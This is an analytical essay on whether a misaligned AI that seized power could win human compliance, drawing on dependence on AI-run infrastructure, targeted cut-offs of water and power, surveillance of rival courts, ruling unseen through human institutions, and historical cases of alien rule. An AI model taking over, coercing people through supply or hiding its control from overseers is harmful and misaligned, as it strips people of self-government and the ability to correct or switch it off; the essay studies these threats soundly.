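Applying a rule to one person is easier for a ruler than settling a dispute. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an AI judged individuals, with real consequences for them. The AI examined 247 students about programming exercises in 546 sittings. No staff were in the room, and nobody reviewed grades before the system recorded them. Model spending averaged at most $1.37 per sitting, and the system needed its backup model on only 3 of 2,192 calls. A human examiner would have spent about 146 hours on the same exams.

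Students could appeal to human teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. There were 23 appeals across 461 graded results, and 13 of them came from one recurring error, which the staff then corrected for every student it had affected. Common-mode failure would produce this pattern. If another copy of the same model had heard the appeals, it might have repeated the mistake.

The low number of appeals is encouraging, but students may have accepted a grade they thought unfair because appealing took effort. Grading was also much easier than judging a typical land dispute. The examiner had the code, the student had no opponent, and the university's authority made the grade count. In a case like the Andar vineyard, an AI could compare old documents quickly and might notice a forgery that a judge would miss. It would still have to decide which elderly witness to believe, and its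 ruling would settle the dispute only if the losing family left the vines alone.

The Taliban met that last requirement and the village councils did not. An AI ruler could settle property disputes only if the losers expected it to enforce its decisions. It could improve on the councils by keeping a single public record of its verdicts, which would stop people from taking the same case from one office to another. Its verdicts might also give the winners a stake in its survival.

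Of the four parts, steady supply has the most relevant evidence that an AI could provide it, though that evidence comes from systems that advise people. Published rules and even-handed verdicts seem technically achievable, but nobody has shown that an AI could provide them to a population with no human authority to appeal to. If an AI ruler could provide only steady supply, the argument that people would comply by default would have to rest on their need for its services instead of on predictable order.

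### Dependence without a threat

An AI could make people dependent on it without threatening anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this might happen. A company adopts AI because it would otherwise fall behind its competitors. Once AI manages complicated operations at high speed, managers need more AI to supervise them. Each decision to hand over more work seems sensible because it saves time or money. But people lose the skills to do the work themselves, and switching the systems off would take away their livelihoods.

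Hendrycks and colleagues present this as likely, but they have not measured it. Their account explains why people might fail to switch an AI off, which is different from obeying it. A hospital director who dislikes the AI that manages the drug supply may leave it running because patients would die otherwise. That choice protects the AI, but it does not make the director obey an order to keep a curfew or report a colleague. Similarly, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical ability to stop an AI, yet be unable to use either because it has no workable alternative.

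People's dependence on an AI ruler can therefore protect it from being shut down, even if it supplies everyone. To get people to follow its rules, it must be able to cut off those who disobey.

### The power to cut people off

A threat to cut off supplies works better the more precisely the ruler can target it. Electricity companies with smart meters can disconnect a single home remotely. Cutting off one household's water usually means sending someone to close a valve, and cutting off one household's clean air is impossible.

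Suppose 100 homes share a power cable and the AI can disconnect only the whole cable. It does so in any month when at least one household breaks a rule, and it never misses an offence. If each household has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a rule each month, a family that obeys still has an 86 per cent chance of losing power because of its neighbours. Disobeying raises that to 100 per cent, so obeying reduces the family's risk by only 14 percentage points. If the AI could disconnect each home separately, obeying would reduce the risk by the full 100 points, and the family would have a much stronger incentive to obey.

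Collective punishment can still work if neighbours start policing one another, because a family that cannot protect itself by obeying may try to stop others from disobeying. But it also gives obedient households a shared grievance. An AI ruler would provide more predictable order with individual penalties, which require good information about who did what.

Even a well-targeted threat is limited if carrying it out would hurt the ruler. A power station cannot easily run without its engineers, so cutting off power to their homes could disrupt the electricity supply.

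### Suppliers that people can replace

A supplier's power to compel people depends on how long they can manage without it and how long they would need to replace it. If a town can last five days without deliveries and find another supplier in three, a threat to stop deliveries is an inconvenience. If finding another supplier takes five months, the town may have to accept almost any terms.

By this measure, the AI that reviews outages in California has little power over anyone. If the grid operator switched it off tomorrow, the operator's analysts could presumably go back to reviewing each day's outages themselves, which took about 40 hours of work, or a day for five people. That would change if the operator dismissed those analysts, stopped training new ones and then let the number of requests grow tenfold because the AI could handle them. Nobody could then take over the AI's work in time,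 even if the software were the same.

Physical equipment can take even longer to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues note that large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on the grid, can take years to replace. An AI ruler that controlled the factories making them would still have leverage over a city whose engineers could run everything else.

Spare equipment is not enough to escape this kind of dependence. In a hypothetical case, an AI stops the normal water supply to three towns for 30 days. Each town has three days of stored water, and two own hand-operated pumps that can deliver half the usual amount.

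| Town | Time needed to start the pumps | Days without water | Supply after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pumps | Not possible | 27 | None until the AI restores it |
| Pumps, but nobody has practised | 13 days | 10 | Half the usual amount |
| Pumps and a trained crew | 2 days | 0 | Half the usual amount |

The second and third towns own the same pumps, but only the third could refuse the AI's demands without running out of water. Even there, people would have to live on half their usual water, and some might prefer to obey. A fallback can weaken the AI's threat even if it provides worse service than the AI, but the worse the service, the more people will want to give in.

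### Keeping the ability to take over

Governments have begun to ask infrastructure companies to prepare for something similar, though with human attackers in mind. In May 2026 CISA launched an initiative called CI Fortify to help companies keep operating during a cyber conflict. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that companies should plan to operate safely while cut off from outside networks for weeks or months. They should assume that telephone, internet and outside suppliers may be unreliable and that an attacker may already have some access to their control systems, and they should practise switching to manual processes. In July, ASD's ACSC (2026) published a guide to isolating the most important control systems.

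These precautions would also make an AI supplier easier to replace, but they have limits. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) points out that the guidance is not binding. The guidance is also designed for a disruption that eventually ends, whereas an AI ruler might keep control of the systems indefinitely. Three months of stored fuel and spare parts would not free a city from such a ruler unless people could use that time to build a supply of their own.

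The backup must also be independent of the AI it is supposed to replace. A second control room running the same model could fail in the same way as the first, and an AI ruler could attack both by the same route. Manual valves and paper diagrams are slow to use, but nobody can disable them through a network.

Skills may be the hardest part to preserve. The guidance from the nine agencies warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need during a failure, and recommends training to maintain them. *AI in the Power Sector*, from Utility Dive, reports that New York audited utilities' use of AI and cited their "growing dependency" as a risk. The problem is likely to get worse as the systems improve. An AI that fails every month gives engineers regular practice at taking over, but after ten years without a fault, a utility may struggle to justify paying people to rehearse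 work that the AI does better, and the engineers who remember how to run the pumps by hand may have retired.

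## Would people accept a competent ruler that is not human?

The argument's second premise is that people comply with whoever runs essential systems predictably. The evidence for it so far comes from human rulers, most of whom shared a language and a religion with the people they ruled. An AI would be an outsider in every society, and people might reject its rule even if they would accept the same rule from a neighbour. The closest historical evidence concerns foreigners who governed well.

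### Hechter's case for government by outsiders

In *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (2013), the sociologist Michael Hechter uses "alien rule" to mean any arrangement in which members of one cultural group govern another. Besides colonies and military occupations, he counts corporations, university departments and families. Hechter thinks outsiders can overcome people's commonly assumed preference for rulers from their own group.

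Hechter (2015) argues in *Legitimating Alien Rule* that foreign rulers need to govern effectively and fairly to be accepted. Effective government provides a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit the people's culture. Fair government follows procedural justice, roughly by hearing both sides and applying the same rules to everyone. If Hechter is right, an AI's strangeness would be a handicap, but good government could make up for it.

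Hechter (2021) writes in *Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine* that alien rulers are at best indifferent to their subjects and more often exploit them. In the 1840s, Ireland kept exporting grain and beef to Britain after blight destroyed the potatoes that Irish peasants lived on. In 1932 and 1933, the Soviet government kept exporting food from Ukraine while Ukrainians starved. Hechter argues that the British and Soviet governments could ignore the deaths because Ireland and Ukraine had little influence over them and kept producing food.

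People in both regions therefore kept supplying food to rulers who let them starve. Coercion explains much of this in Ukraine, where Soviet officials confiscated food and closed the borders to starving peasants. People may keep working for a ruler without accepting it.

Hechter argues that in the better cases, the rulers governed well because they gained from it. They had a reason to treat a region decently if it could credibly threaten to break away or if its growth enriched the centre. This is close to Olson's account of the stationary bandit, and it raises the same problem for an AI ruler that needs nothing from people.

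### The hired magistrate of Genoa

One case Hechter counts as a success is medieval Genoa, where two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, fought over the city for much of the time between 1164 and 1194. In 1194 the Holy Roman Emperor wanted Genoa's fleet for an attack on Sicily, and his agent proposed that an outsider govern the city. This official, the podestà, commanded its soldiers, judged its disputes and ran its administration, usually for one year. The economic historian Avner Greif writes in *Building a State* that the first podestà died during the Sicilian campaign. The Genoese liked the arrangement enough to appoint another without asking the emperor, who refused to recognise the new podestà.

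The Genoese worked hard to keep their podestà an outsider. A council with members from different parts of the city chose him. He and his close relatives could not marry, buy property or do business in Genoa, or socialise with its people. He moved between quarters so that he would not grow close to any quarter's dominant clan. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, pay any fines, and then leave for several years.

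He was also weak, and Greif argues that this was why the system worked. To use invented numbers, suppose each clan has 100 armed men and the podestà has 40. If one clan attacks the other, the podestà joins the defenders, and the attackers face 140 men. He cannot make himself dictator, because the clans together have 200 men, but with 250 of his own he could ignore them both. He could take a bribe to help the attackers, but after winning they would far outnumber him and could refuse to pay, so his salary is the safer choice.

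Genoa grew rich under this system. By Greif's estimate, long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, about twice the rate of the previous three decades. In 1314 it was worth more than 46 times as much as in 1160. The earliest figures are rough because they depend on one notary's surviving records. Genoa was also winning wars and trading rights abroad, although Greif thinks peace at home helped make that possible.

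The podestà kept the clans from fighting but did not disarm them. They continued to fortify their houses and teach their children to take revenge, and people killed their enemies even in churches. The system broke down by 1339, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two centuries. For almost 150 years the Genoese had accepted an outsider as a referee while remaining loyal to their clans.

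Genoa is better evidence that people value a neutral ruler than that they will accept a foreign one. A podestà came from another Italian city and shared the religion of the people he judged, and the clans had agreed to his appointment.

### Japanese rule in Taiwan and Korea

Japan imposed its rule on Taiwan, which it took from China in 1895, and on Korea, which it annexed in 1910. It governed both until 1945, and Koreans resisted more. *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009) explains the difference by arguing that nationalist movements need people willing to take part and a public that wants self-rule. More people are willing to take part when the occupier strips local leaders of their authority and offers them little in return. Fewer people want self-rule when the occupier governs fairly and effectively. The comparison suggests that resistance was weaker where local elites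 had better opportunities and government was fairer.

Other differences between the two countries could explain much of this. Korea had its own monarchy and centuries of history as a state before it lost its independence. Taiwan had been a frontier territory of the Qing empire, whose rulers were themselves outsiders to most Taiwanese, so many Taiwanese had exchanged one distant government for another. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of this history from the effect of fair government.

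Taiwan's acceptance of Japanese rule also came after many people had been killed. According to Taiwan Review, a government magazine, about 7,000 Taiwanese soldiers and thousands of civilians were casualties of the takeover. Thousands more died in a revolt in 1915, the last major uprising against the Japanese. The fairness of the later government may have mattered, but people judged it knowing what had happened to those who resisted.

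Japanese colonial officials in Taiwan surveyed the land, settled who owned it, and listed who was entitled to live in each village. The survey gave farmers clear title to their land and also gave the police a list that made it hard for rebels to hide. Taiwan Today reports that crime and resistance then fell markedly, and attributes this partly to the survey and partly to Japan's superior army. An AI ruler that ran electricity and water would have a similar register from its first day, and it would be hard to tell whether people obeyed because of the service or the surveillance.

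### Knowing how to govern fairly is not enough

An occupier can become legitimate by meeting Hechter's two conditions, but a ruler can know what fair government requires and still fail to provide it.

Iraq, another of Hechter's cases, illustrates the difficulty. American officials arrived in 2003 badly wanting a stable country, and they could learn from the successful occupations of Germany and Japan. But they dissolved the Iraqi army, which left several hundred thousand trained soldiers unemployed and humiliated. Occupiers answer to voters and ministers at home, stay for short tours and depend on local allies with grudges of their own.

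An AI ruler might escape some of these pressures, since it would have no election to win and could know more about a district than any visiting official. But it could know exactly what fair rule required and still prefer to use its resources for something else. The Genoese relied on a salary, an audit and more soldiers than their podestà had, rather than on his knowledge of good government.

### An outsider in the laboratory

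Historical outsiders differ from native rulers in more than their origin. A conqueror, for example, also has an army. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, including Hechter, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment designed to separate the effect of being an outsider from that of a ruler's other characteristics. The participants were American and Israeli college students.

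The researchers found that people complied less with outsiders than with native rulers, and that the power to punish did not make up the difference. This counts against the second premise as it stands, because it suggests that people consider who the ruler is as well as what the ruler can do to them.

The experiment is weaker evidence against Hechter. It compared an outsider with a native who was otherwise similar, so it cannot show whether people would choose a good outsider over a bad native. A ruler in a laboratory session also cannot build a reputation over ten years, and researchers could not threaten students with anything like the loss of their water supply.

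A ruler can survive when fewer people comply willingly, but it needs more enforcement. In the earlier example of a ruler that taxed 1,000 households, 700 paid willingly and just over 60 investigations a month were enough. If only 500 paid willingly because the ruler was an outsider, it would need just over 100 a month. A human tax office might struggle to find the extra inspectors, but an AI with a meter in every house might handle the extra investigations easily, as long as it could also collect the fines.

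### What people say about being governed by AI

The podestà and the Japanese were still human. Surveys can measure attitudes to AI directly, but most cover AI only as a tool or adviser, and approval of AI in those roles is poor evidence that people would accept it as a ruler.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults from June 2025. The survey asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various areas. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in decisions about AI, put more pointed questions to 1,103 people in 69 countries in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It recruited them online and two-thirds were under 35, so they do not represent the world's population.

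| What the question described | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI searching for fraud in benefits claims | American adults | 70% wanted it to have at least a small role |
| AI "making decisions about how to govern the country" | American adults | 4% wanted a big role, 23% a small one, 60% none |
| AI helping people understand an issue while they decide | Online participants in 69 countries | 49.7% chose this for community decisions |
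| AI deciding on people's behalf | Online participants in 69 countries | 3.7% chose this for community decisions |
| AI deciding the rules everyone lives under, supposing it was more accurate than humans | Online participants in 69 countries | 65.8% said it should never do so |
| AI setting a criminal sentence, on the same supposition | Online participants in 69 countries | 70.6% said it should never do so |

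Support for AI falls steeply as its role moves from helping with decisions to making them. The drop partly reflects a dislike of handing decisions to anyone, since only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to make community decisions for them.

The last two questions are the most relevant to Hechter's argument, because respondents had to assume the AI was better at the job. Most still said no. In an earlier round of the dialogues, which had 1,052 participants according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, about 37 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. People can evidently believe that an AI would decide well and still think it should not decide. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group endorsed the explanation that humans should make the decision because it affects humans.

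Other studies have found similar results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers in public administration. They saw AI as more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them, and they consistently saw fully autonomous decisions as illegitimate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60 per cent of participants approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians three-quarters. The politicians could therefore always outvote the AI.

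So far, people have not become more accepting of AI as they have grown more familiar with it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey on how acceptable people would find it for an AI system to make various decisions, including those about loans, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. Acceptance fell between the waves. In the Pew surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025.

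A sizeable minority nevertheless favours giving AI political authority. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also cites an older survey in which 25 per cent of respondents favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports another result from the dialogues, in which 28 per cent agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome. Most of these people would probably not inform on their neighbours for an AI ruler, but a ruler needs active help from only a few people, so a small fraction of this minority could be enough.

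AI could also make unwelcome decisions easier to accept. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 181 people encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Some used a display that combined predicted support for a policy with personal experiences collected by an AI interviewer. They saw the decisions as more legitimate and had more trust than the others. The tool helped people understand one another and did not rule anyone, but an AI ruler could use the same technique to make its own decisions look fair.

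None of these surveys covered an AI that people could not remove from power. Someone who favours letting an AI make important decisions may well assume that voters could remove it at an election. Support for an AI ruler is therefore probably lower than the lowest figures for AI in government.

But the surveys are much weaker evidence about whether people would comply. They asked people who had running water and a human government what they would prefer. The resident of Rocinha accepted a drug gang's rules, but would hardly have told a pollster that the gang ought to make them. The surveys do suggest that an AI ruler could not count on legitimacy, even if it governed well. It would have to rely more on fear, dependence and vested interests, and spend more on enforcement.

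### Conflict, attachment and reactance

Surveys record individual opinions, but rulers also have to worry about what people do together. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises two scenarios in which AI gradually takes over and society barely objects. One is the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, and the other is a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, as if nobody would notice and try to stop it.

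Jedlička expects organised conflict. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the screenwriters' demands for limits on AI. He imagines two hostile camps: "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes would depend on AI systems, and opponents who had lost work or independence to them. The loyalists would have what accounts of human rulers call a vested interest in the AI's survival.

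Attachment could increase the number of loyalists. Jedlička describes an experiment in which young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. He thinks people may form stronger bonds with machines that can talk. Someone who had grown up with an AI carer might defend an AI ruler out of affection. Adults already seem to distinguish between AI systems and their makers. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 36.9 per cent of participants in the dialogues distrusted AI companies, but only 15.5 per cent distrusted AI chatbots.

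Reactance would make people less willing to accept an AI ruler. The psychologist Jack Brehm used this word in 1966 for people's motivation to regain a freedom they value when they think someone is taking it away. An AI that watched people closely and told them how to live could provoke this reaction even if its advice was good. This is a problem for Kilcullen's claim that the content of rules hardly matters, because even a predictably enforced ban takes away a freedom. In one Mosul survey, most respondents reported everyday resistance to Islamic State despite thinking it had improved some services, which looks a lot like reactance.

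Jedlička makes a good case that an AI takeover would meet opposition, but a weaker case that the opposition would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. His argument also applies mainly to the years when people can still vote, strike and change the law, whereas the second premise is about what they would do afterwards.

He also accepts that a long quiet period could come before any revolt. A simple model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Jedlička cites, shows how people can stay calm even when they are close to revolt. Suppose 100 people differ in how many others must protest before they will join. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person protests, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the only change is that the second person needs two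 others instead of one, the first person protests alone.

The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so the lack of protest in a city is weak evidence of how its people feel. Under this model, an AI ruler might also keep the peace without winning anyone over. If it could find and stop the first few protesters every time, the other 97 might never learn how many people agreed with them.

### A ruler nobody notices

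Reactance depends on people noticing that they have lost something. If the water keeps running, the same officials answer the telephone and the tax bill has not changed, most families may not realise that anyone new is in charge. Kasirzadeh compares the way such harms might build up to the slow heating of water with a frog in it.

In a survey of Americans by Kennedy and colleagues, 57 per cent said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 61 per cent wanted more control over how it was used. Fifty-three per cent were not confident that they could tell AI-made material from human work.

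Human rulers have governed through other people's institutions before. The Taliban decided what children learned in schools that the Afghan government paid for. Hechter recounts that during the Second World War, Germany let the Danes keep their own government in return for food and the use of airfields, which made the occupation cheap. But both rulers were visible. Danes knew that German soldiers were in their country, and Afghan parents could read a letter from the Taliban on the school wall.

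If an AI ruled unseen, people would keep obeying the law for the reasons they had before, without having accepted a machine as a ruler. The second premise would hold, but only because the AI was using the name of a human government that people considered legitimate.

Staying hidden would also limit what the AI could do. It could not announce rules or threaten people in its own name. It would have to work through ministers, judges and engineers, some of whom would probably find out and might refuse to cooperate. The further its goals were from what a human government would plausibly do, the harder its orders would be to explain. It might stay hidden for decades if it wanted only to keep the power stations running, but it would soon have to explain itself if it wanted half the country's farmland for solar panels. People who discovered the truth might feel deceived as well as ruled, but by then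 they might have lost the skills and equipment they would need to manage without it.

### How far an AI ruler resembles a hired outsider

An AI ruler would start with some of the independence from local interests that the Genoese tried to give their podestà by regulation. It would have no cousins in the city, no daughter to marry into a clan and no shop to favour. An AI that ruled openly would probably be accepted most easily in a divided society, where each side might prefer it to government by the other. The Genoese clans accepted an outsider because they distrusted each other more than they distrusted him, and people who had lived through years of civil war might make the same choice.

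But an AI that is neutral between two clans may still have interests of its own. If it is misaligned, its goals could conflict with the interests of both.

It is hard to say whether an AI would be more or less alien than a foreign official. Developers train AI systems on human writing, so an AI could speak to each household in its own dialect and quote its scriptures, which few colonial governors could do. It could also easily provide schooling suited to each culture, which Hechter considers part of effective government. But fluency would not address the concern of many people who objected to AI decisions, which was that the AI would not have to live with the results.

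The larger differences concern how its rule would begin and whether anyone could end it.

| | Podestà of Genoa | Japanese government of Taiwan | AI ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of rule | The city agreed to it | Conquest | Takes power against the will of the humans responsible for it |
| Length of rule | Usually one year per podestà | Fifty years | No fixed term |
| Strength | Weaker than either clan | Stronger than any force on the island | Possibly stronger than all its subjects together |
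| Outside check | Auditors and a council | The government in Tokyo | None that it could not refuse |
| How people could be rid of it | Wait for the term to end | Japan lost a world war | Perhaps no way |

An AI ruler could copy some of the Genoese rules by promising to hand power to a different model every year, publish its records and let human auditors inspect them. The promise would be worth little if the new model had the same goals, or if the auditors could do nothing about what they found. The Genoese could make a podestà pay his fines because they had more armed men than he did. He also needed a good reputation to get his next job in another city, an incentive that an AI already ruling everyone would lack.

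A closer parallel to the podestà would be an AI that a city hired to run its administration for a year and could switch off. Hechter has speculated about an international market where governments could buy such services, though he had human providers in mind. Some people who tell pollsters they would let an AI make important decisions may be imagining something like this. Like an AI, a podestà did not have to live with the results of his judgments, since he left when his term ended. The Genoese accepted this for almost a century and a half, though they could always send a podestà home.

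## What resisters could offer against a competent AI ruler

The argument's third premise is that resisters could not offer a rival order. They would probably have no power stations, reservoirs or food depots of their own, but armed groups have often won obedience while providing very little. The Taliban, for example, sent judges around rural Afghanistan by motorbike and left the government to pay for schools and clinics.

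### Competing on one service

Resisters can concentrate on whatever a ruler does badly. Suppose a family rates the ruler's electricity and water at 9 points each and its court at 3, while the resisters offer only a court, which the family rates at 6. If the family had to choose one side for everything, it would choose the ruler, by 21 points to 6. But if it can choose each service separately, it will keep the ruler's electricity and water and take its disputes to the resisters' court, for a total of 24.

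Resisters can compete in this way only if people can take justice from one side and electricity from the other. Residents of Medellín can do this because the city doesn't cut off water to someone who asks a gang to collect a debt. An AI ruler could remove the choice by providing services only to people who obey it completely. A family that took one quarrel to the resisters' judge would then lose its water and electricity, so it would have to choose between the whole packages, worth 21 and 6.

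The AI could deter families from using the resisters' court by catching only some of those who did. Suppose that using the court is worth $500 to a family, and that being caught would mean a month without water and power, which would cost it $6,000. On average, the family loses by using the court if the chance of discovery is more than one in twelve. Most families would want the chance to be much lower than that before risking their water.

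Even so, detecting one breach in twelve could take very close surveillance. A water meter can't show where a household took a dispute about a wall. The AI would have to follow meetings and conversations, and tell a secret verdict from an ordinary agreement between neighbours. Some verdicts have visible results, such as a family suddenly giving up a field, but a lesson in someone's kitchen leaves much less evidence.

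Mistakes would also undermine the order the AI was trying to protect. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 households use the secret court, and that each month the AI identifies 90 per cent of them but wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the rest. It would cut off 900 guilty households and 990 innocent ones. If the errors were random, about 11 per cent of the households that always obeyed would lose their water at least once in a year. Obeying would still be much safer than disobeying, but it would no longer guarantee water. A more accurate AI could avoid most of this problem.

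Cutting people off also weakens the threat, because a household that has already lost its water has less to fear from helping the resisters. The AI would need to restore the supply once the household obeyed, or have a further punishment ready. It could make its task easier by punishing only serious offences, but then the resisters could compete on everything else.

### Ireland's republican courts

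Ireland had two governments between 1919 and 1921, and many people used both. In the British general election of December 1918, the separatist party Sinn Féin won most of Ireland's seats. Its members refused to sit in London and met in Dublin as Dáil Éireann, the parliament of a republic that Britain did not recognise. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) then fought a guerrilla war against British forces until a truce in July 1921.

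The republic's courts began without the Dáil. In *Revolutionary Justice*, a History Ireland article, the former judge Mary Kotsonouris explains that smallholders in the west were terrorising landowners into giving up their property, and that local leaders set up tribunals to stop the violence spreading. Dorney's *The Rise and Fall of the Dáil Courts, 1919-1922* explains that the British authorities tolerated these tribunals at first because they were voluntary and calmed the countryside. The British army even wrote approvingly of them.

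In June 1920 the Dáil decreed a national system of civil and criminal courts. Conventions of local organisations elected the parish judges, and a Catholic curate often presided. *Improvised justice* (Whelan and Biggins, 2025) describes sittings in schools, pubs and barns, without robes or wigs. The judges mostly applied British law. In 1922 one court used an 1878 act to make a landlord install two toilets in his tenement houses. The courts therefore offered people familiar law that was cheaper and closer to home.

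The IRA had no prisons, so when tenants in County Galway refused to accept a verdict about farmland, Dorney writes, IRA men rowed them to an island in Lough Corrib and left them there until they gave in.

The IRA also drove people away from the British courts. According to an extract from July 1920 reprinted by the Irish Independent (2020), only 18 of the 78 people on the jury lists answered their names at Waterford, and the judge blamed threatening notices. In County Cork, 12 of 296 jurors attended. As with the Taliban's courts, nobody can say how many people preferred the new judges and how many had been frightened away from the old ones.

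Having two systems made the law less predictable. In a case Whelan and Biggins describe, a British court acquitted a woman of stealing a fur coat from Arnotts, a Dublin department store. She sued the store in a Dáil court for false imprisonment and won, but Arnotts won on appeal. Kevin O'Higgins, a minister in the government that later abolished the Dáil courts, complained that people losing in one court would go to the other for an order to stop the case. The competing jirgas in Paktya had let people do much the same thing.

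British forces began to suppress the courts in the autumn of 1920, and by early 1921 the courts' activity had fallen by two-thirds. They survived in hiding but recovered strongly only during the truce, when the British had largely stopped raiding them. Companies and local councils then brought them a great deal of new business. An AI ruler that could find most hearings might never give resisters such a break from raids.

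### Britain's attempt to withhold money

The Dáil also took over much of local government. After Sinn Féin's victories in the 1920 local elections, most county councils outside the north-east pledged allegiance to the Dáil. *Collecting the Rates*, a chapter of *Defying the IRA?*, recounts that in July the British government withdrew grants from councils that refused to submit their accounts.

It failed largely because most county council income came from the rates, a local property tax. In *Statement on the Dáil Department of Local Government*, Cosgrave, the Dáil's minister for local government, put the shortfall at £1 million a year, but estimated that British grants had covered only about an eighth of local authorities' spending. The Dáil could do little to replace the grants. According to Dáil 100's *Ministry of Local Government*, it managed a loan of £100,000 in early 1921, much less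 than the councils needed. Services deteriorated across nearly all of Ireland, yet the overwhelming majority of councils continued to recognise the Dáil.

Ratepayers were less steadfast, and a council's declared allegiance evidently did not guarantee that people would fund it. Some loyalists refused on principle to pay a rebel council, but people more often withheld payment because they were short of money or thought they were getting poor value. The IRA was digging up roads to obstruct British vehicles, and large ratepayers in Galway told a collector they would not pay because the roads were so bad. In December 1920 O'Higgins, then working in the Dáil's local government department, warned collectors to "Collect or resign, or take the consequences".

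The Dáil left other services to Britain. The Irish took over the post in April 1922, after the peace treaty, according to the Éire Philatelic Association's *History, Pt.4. The Civil War*. The postal savings bank followed only in 1924, because the new state lacked the accountants and equipment. The Dáil also had generous supporters abroad. Adams found in *Funding the new Republic* that 67 per cent of the £1,120,328 the Dáil collected and held in Dublin during the war came from the United States.

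In 1950, Cosgrave recalled that British ministers had admitted after the truce that losing civil control was the "fatal blow" to their authority in Ireland. He was reporting a compliment to his own department, so his account calls for some caution. Maguire's *The civil service and the revolution in Ireland 1912-38* gives more weight to British incompetence. An official inquiry in 1920 concluded the British administration in Dublin "does not administer". Maguire argues that the IRA's campaign could not have toppled a state, and that the failure of British government created the opening for the Dáil.

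The Irish case is hard to apply to a competent AI mainly because the AI could make its own courts faster and cheaper once it noticed people taking disputes elsewhere. Resisters would do better to offer something the AI would not or could not provide.

### Poland's secret state

Resisters in occupied Poland provided several things the Germans had banned. Germany and the Soviet Union divided the country in 1939, and Germany held all of it after attacking the Soviet Union in 1941. Studium Polski Podziemnej's *The Polish Underground State and The Home Army (1939-45)* describes the Germans' long-term aim as exterminating the Poles. In September 1939, just before Warsaw surrendered, Polish officers founded an organisation that grew into an army and a secret civil administration.

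The administration had departments much like those of the pre-war government. The Warsaw Institute Review lists departments for justice, social care, farming, the press and education. The Germans had closed Polish universities and most secondary schools, so teachers held secret classes in private homes. The underground also set up courts, which mostly tried people accused of collaborating or informing rather than settling quarrels between neighbours. The Institute of National Remembrance's *The Polish Underground State 1939-1945* adds that the underground created Żegota, a council for helping Jews, which had no pre-war equivalent.

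Poles went on working in the railways, the electricity supply and food rationing under German control, and the Polish underground did not try to run these services. A railway clerk could collect German ration cards and send a daughter to a secret lesson the same evening, as long as nobody informed on the teacher. German rations were too small to live on, so city people also depended on the black market. Control of supply therefore gave the Germans less leverage than if they had fed people properly.

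Obedience did not make Poles much safer either. German police seized people from the streets for forced labour and shot hostages for what others had done. Under Kilcullen's theory, this gave Poles little reason to obey and good reason to look for another authority. An AI ruler that reliably left obedient people alone would be much harder to oppose.

The underground had support that few resistance movements could expect. It answered to the Polish government in exile in London, which sent money and parachuted in trained agents. Britain gained too, since Polish agents provided more than half of its intelligence from the continent, according to Browne (2018) in *Poland's Underground State*.

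The underground kept Polish education and government going for more than five years, but it did not free Poland. The Germans crushed its uprising in Warsaw in 1944, killed well over 100,000 civilians and destroyed most of the city. The Soviet army then drove out the Germans, and the Soviet Union arrested the underground's leaders and installed a communist government. A rival order can last for years and have wide support without being able to remove the ruler.

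Both the Irish and the Poles relied on people beyond the ruler's reach. If an AI ruled one country, resisters might get equipment and money from neighbouring countries, but if it ruled everywhere, they would have no outside supporters like those in London or New York.

### Small disobedience in Mosul

Mosul's residents had to resist Islamic State without a rival government like the Dáil or the Polish underground. *How ordinary Iraqis resisted the Islamic State* describes a 2018 survey of 1,022 of them. In it, 83 per cent reported some everyday resistance, and 62 per cent said they had refused to cooperate with the group's institutions, for example by not paying taxes or by withdrawing from its schools. Only 22 per cent reported open acts such as displaying slogans or confronting members, and 6 per cent said they had joined a public demonstration.

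The 83 per cent figure covers many different acts, and no more than 37 per cent of people reported any one of them. If a random fifth of people reported each of eight acts, independently of the others, 83 per cent would have reported at least one. Some of the acts, such as smoking, listening to music and working slowly, may also have had little to do with politics. The researchers accept this, but argue that private disobedience still damaged a regime that was trying to make everyone pious.

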